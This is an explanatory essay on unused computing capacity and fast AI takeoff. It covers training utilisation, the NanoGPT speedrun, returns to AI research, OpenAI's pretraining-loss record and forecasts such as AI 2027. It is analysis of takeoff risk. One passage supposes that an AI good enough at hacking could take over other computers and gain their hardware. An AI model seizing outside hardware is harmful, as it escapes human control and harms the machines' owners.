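All these estimates count operations, so they leave out the time chips lose waiting for data or for each other. Engineers measure this loss by utilisation, the rate at which a chip does the arithmetic that training requires, divided by its peak speed. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports utilisation of 38 to 43% for the largest model, which Meta trained on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Perfect code would have made that run at most 2.6 times faster (1 / 0.38).

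Smaller runs can use slightly more of a chip's peak speed. A guide on Mintlify, a documentation site, records a run of 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP that took 10,949 seconds on eight H100s. Each chip averaged 494 trillion operations per second, half the H100's peak of about 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers, so better code could at most double the speed. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak and would raise the maximum speedup to four times, or about five times for Meta's run. According to the guide, 8-bit training makes each step much faster but slightly less accurate.

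No program reaches the peak in practice, and even Schardl's best hand-tuned matrix multiplication reached only 58% of it. The remaining waste in a well-run training job is therefore tiny compared with the factor of 53,000 between Python and tuned code, and developers can remove it only once. Utilisation excludes failed runs and chips idle between jobs, so a company's total waste may be larger.

Older training code left much more room for improvement. In a note by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill estimates that training a model like GPT-2 became 707 times faster on the same hardware after 2019. Better methods cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to a factor of 30 or 40 over seven years. The remaining factor of roughly 20 would then come from doing the operations faster, for example with 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention,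 a program that moves less data in and out of the chip's memory.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In AI training, the closest thing to Gwern's examples is a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, and the fastest time wins. Because the hardware and the target never change, any improvement must come from software or data. The starting point, in May 2024, was Andrej Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

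By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. METR sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it a further 3.0 times faster, and new inventions a further 1.6 times. Much of the speed-up therefore came from applying what researchers already knew. Straightforward or moderately difficult changes accounted for a factor of about 21 out of the total 31. One contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library.

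AI agents shared the credit for four of these records. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea, but notes that recent human records were not very different. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

Progress was slow for long stretches. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and most records since January 2025 have cut the time by less than 3%. Two much larger improvements came in 2026. The first combined several changes, including more 8-bit arithmetic and a large table of short word sequences, and cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 39.9. Brunborg (2026) announced the second on 28 October in *N-gram hinted language modeling*. It cut the time by a factor of six, to 6.7 seconds, which is about 400 times faster than the starting point.

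Brunborg gained the speed by using hardware that earlier contestants had left mostly idle. The machine has ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as eight H100s, and Brunborg used the CPUs to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text (tokens are words or pieces of words). For each short sequence of tokens, the table lists what most often came next. The model receives these continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. It can then predict repeated passages that it has never trained on. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, among others, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19.

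This is a rare case of a sudden, large gain on a task that dozens of people had already optimised for more than two years, and it used literally idle hardware, as Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind. But the contest doesn't limit how much text a contestant may put in a table, and a model that looks up a phrase may be less capable than one that reached the same loss by training alone. Brunborg says most of the gain comes from standard phrases and other ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements. Large models are trained on far more text and can already predict many of these phrases, so the hints would probably help them less.

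Some ideas from the speedrun work at larger scales. The speedrun's third record introduced Muon, a new optimiser that the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. METR expects that tricks which help only small models will not transfer in the same way.

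## From unused capacity to fast takeoff: the argument and the evidence up to 2026

Unused capacity could produce a jump in capability in two ways. The first is the overhang that Muehlhauser and Salamon described, in which whoever finds a missing idea can immediately apply it to all the chips that have accumulated. The second can happen even if no capacity was being wasted. A neural network takes far more computation to train than to run, so the company that trains the first human-level system already has enough chips to run a great many copies of it.

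The chips used to train a model could afterwards run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the finished model takes about two, so the same chips could process three times as much text in the time of one training run. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which would take 16,000 H100s about ten weeks at 40% of peak speed. In another ten weeks those chips could process up to 47 trillion tokens, enough for nearly 400,000 copies writing 20 tokens a second without a break. The real number would be much lower, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even a tenth as many copies, nearly 40,000, would be a very large research staff.

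### Whether weaker systems use up the slack first

Both routes assume that the capacity is still unused when the powerful system arrives, which gradualists doubt. They argue that if an AI could reach a high level by using this capacity, a slightly earlier one with somewhat worse algorithms or data should have used it too and become nearly as capable. A new system's copies would likewise mostly replace older models instead of filling idle machines, because AI companies already run weaker models in large numbers.

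The first system with the key idea has a large advantage over everything before it, because systems without the idea cannot use the unused computing capacity at all, however late they come. The dispute is therefore about whether progress comes from a few big ideas or many small ones. The Transformer is the best example of a big idea, but its advantage over the LSTM was modest in small training runs and grew as developers spent years building larger ones. A smooth rise in ability could also have abrupt effects if some task has a threshold. For example, a program just good enough at hacking to take over other computers would also gain their hardware.

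The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He noticed that algorithms and hardware seem to improve at similar rates, within about a factor of two. Over 25 years, for example, better hardware made solving sparse linear systems (large sets of equations with mostly zero coefficients) 10^4 times faster, and better software made it 10^6 times faster. For simulations of many bodies attracting each other, the speedups over 30 years were 10^7 from hardware and 10^10 from software. This is odd, because huge companies make chips, while most algorithms come from small groups who copy one another.

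Hanson prefers the explanation that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but need better hardware to explore them. He later added that people may already know better algorithms that only help on bigger machines. In both cases the rate of algorithmic progress depends on hardware, and Hanson concluded that self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains. The chess programmers' point about testing changes over many quick games fits the first explanation, and the SAT results fit the second. Still, an average over decades could include a few sudden jumps.

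### What a hundredfold gain would be worth

Suppose a company finds a way to train AI with 100 times less compute, and finds it within a month. One way to judge the size of the jump is to ask how long ordinary progress would have taken to deliver the same gain. If progress multiplies efficiency by *g* each year, the answer is log(100) / log(*g*) years:

| Ordinary progress | Growth per year | Years to gain a factor of 100 |
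|---|---|---|
| Software, at Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2.0 |
| Software, at a lower estimate | 3× | 4.2 |
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1× | 3.3 |
| Software at 10× and compute at 4.1× together | 41× | 1.2 |
| Software, as Cotra assumed in 2020 | 1.26–1.41× | 13–20 |

A hundredfold gain in a month would be extraordinary, but at today's fastest estimated rates it would put the company just over a year ahead of the trend. It would matter more if rivals could not copy it, or if it sped up the search for the next gain.

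The last row comes from the best-known forecast based on compute, a 2020 report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra wrote while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, using comparisons that ranged from the computation a brain does while growing up to all the computation evolution did to produce it. Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years, and projected how much compute the largest project could afford. The forecast date is when that project could first afford the required compute, and Cotra's median was around 2050.

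A sudden efficiency gain lowers the computing requirement and brings the date forward, most of all in forecasts that expect slow progress. If the gap was closing by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a hundredfold gain (two orders) would save five years. If it was closing at the combined rate of a factor of 41 a year (1.6 orders), the same gain would save 1.2 years.

Software progress that is persistently faster than assumed can make such a forecast just as wrong as a sudden jump. According to the Epoch AI survey, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that Cotra's date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress. Cotra had lowered the estimated rate partly because researchers may improve fastest on the benchmarks they measure. Cotra's most recent estimate, according to the survey, is somewhere in the 2030s, and a shift that large did not require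 a hardware overhang to be used up suddenly.

### When AI does the research

The hundredfold example treats the discovery as a single event. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems make repeated discoveries using the same chips. Each discovery improves the systems or reduces the computation they need, which lets them discover more.

Whether this speeds up or fizzles out depends on the returns to research, *r*. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. With *r* = 1 efficiency doubles too, and with *r* = 2 it quadruples. Now suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. Then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. If efficiency starts out growing at 10 times a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months, these are the times to a hundredfold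 gain:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00× | 30 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19× | 41 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89× | 18 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71× | 11 months |

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last until physical limits or some other obstacle stops the process, and if *r* is below 1, each takes longer. The long-run outcomes differ greatly, but over the first factor of 100, growth at an *r* of 0.8 looks fairly similar to growth at 1.2, and an outside observer might struggle to tell which applied.

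Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Several assume that software becomes 3 times as efficient each year. If the figure is instead 10 times, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the numerator roughly doubles (log 10 / log 3 is 2.1), which would lift many of the estimates above 1.

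### The compute bottleneck

The main objection is that software has improved partly because training runs have grown. Gains that depend on scale show up in the numerator of *r* as if research alone had produced them. During a software intelligence explosion, the supply of chips would stay roughly constant, so those gains would shrink. Experiments also need chips. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and an AI researcher with no large computer to test on would have the same problem.

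Davidson accepts the objection in principle but thinks its effect is small, because AI companies probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's, and compute grows only a little in a year. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the measured gain is about 3.3 times. If the company tried the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale instead, the gain might be 2.5 times.

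This correction is much smaller than the one for gains measured over a decade of growth, but it still matters when *r* is close to 1. Since *r* depends on the logarithm of the gain, replacing 3.3 with 2.5 reduces *r* by about a quarter, so an *r* of 1.2 would become 0.9. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real figures, which would help settle the question more than another theoretical model would.

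There are other ways around the bottleneck. Better data may not need bigger training runs, and Patel and Han found that data contributed more to recent gains than model design did, at least in small models. AI researchers might also find methods that save a lot of compute at every scale. In the Epoch AI survey, Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, because otherwise people would already have found them. That argument is reasonable for human researchers but weaker for a very large number of tireless AI researchers. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, but still sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

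### AI systems that optimise AI code

AI has already begun to speed up its own training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications used to train Google's Gemini models, which made that code run 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the code must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

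These gains are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are far smaller than a factor of 100, as one would expect from code that good engineers had already tuned. By 2026 AI agents were sharing credit for records in the NanoGPT speedrun, again mostly with shallow ideas.

AI's effect on the researchers themselves is probably larger. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Amdahl's rule also applies to people. Their productivity rises less than their code output because they still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish, and faster coding doesn't shorten those steps.

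### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's pretrained models, before any later training, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens.

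overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of the typical probability given to the right token, that is a rise from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

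Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape, and the token change came with GPT-4o, well before the 2026 bend.

A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not mean a sevenfold change in the rate of software progress, because the relation between loss and effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) is far from linear. Suppose OpenAI's loss followed the curve that Gundlach's team measured for small Transformers, in which the part of the loss above an unavoidable floor shrinks with compute *C* as *C*^(−0.093). Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its code, but the fall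 from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 7 times the effective compute if the floor were zero, and about 130 times if it were 0.5.

The record also does not show how much of the gain came from software and how much from chips. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would mostly settle the question. If the newest models lay on the old curve, OpenAI had trained them with much more compute, and if they lay below it, the methods or the data had improved.

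The LessWrong user gw offered a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw suggested that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and trained a series of larger models on chips it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

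If gw is right, this was a real hardware overhang, in which a software problem kept a company from fully using its chips and loss fell quickly once the problem was gone. But part of the acceleration would then be recovery from a stall, which can't go on indefinitely. Anthropic's figures lend this some support. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

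### Whether lower loss meant a jump in capability

When the trend in OpenAI's loss changed, METR found no matching break in two broad measures of capability, Techkoll reports. These were METR's own capability index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. As a possible explanation, METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning before an answer, and that progress in this skill can raise scores while the loss hardly changes.

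In the years before 2026, models with similar pretraining loss could differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage.

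Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capability improves when loss stays the same, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. Better pretraining would account for roughly the other half. Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for the leading companies' models, but it suggests that a sudden fall in loss would speed up capability gains much less than the loss curve alone implies.

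### Forecasts of a takeoff

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a fast software intelligence explosion in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, each generation speeds up work on the next, and AI far surpasses humans around the end of that year.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than that feedback. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People attribute Anthropic's change to coding agents, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Both changes may simply have come from adopting large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic did later. Epoch AI's findings fit this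 account. Most of its measures of capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not.

Reasoning training would produce a one-off gain, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could produce further gains, so the two explanations of the same curve lead to quite different forecasts. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), the AI researcher Ege Erdil argued for a much longer wait of several decades.
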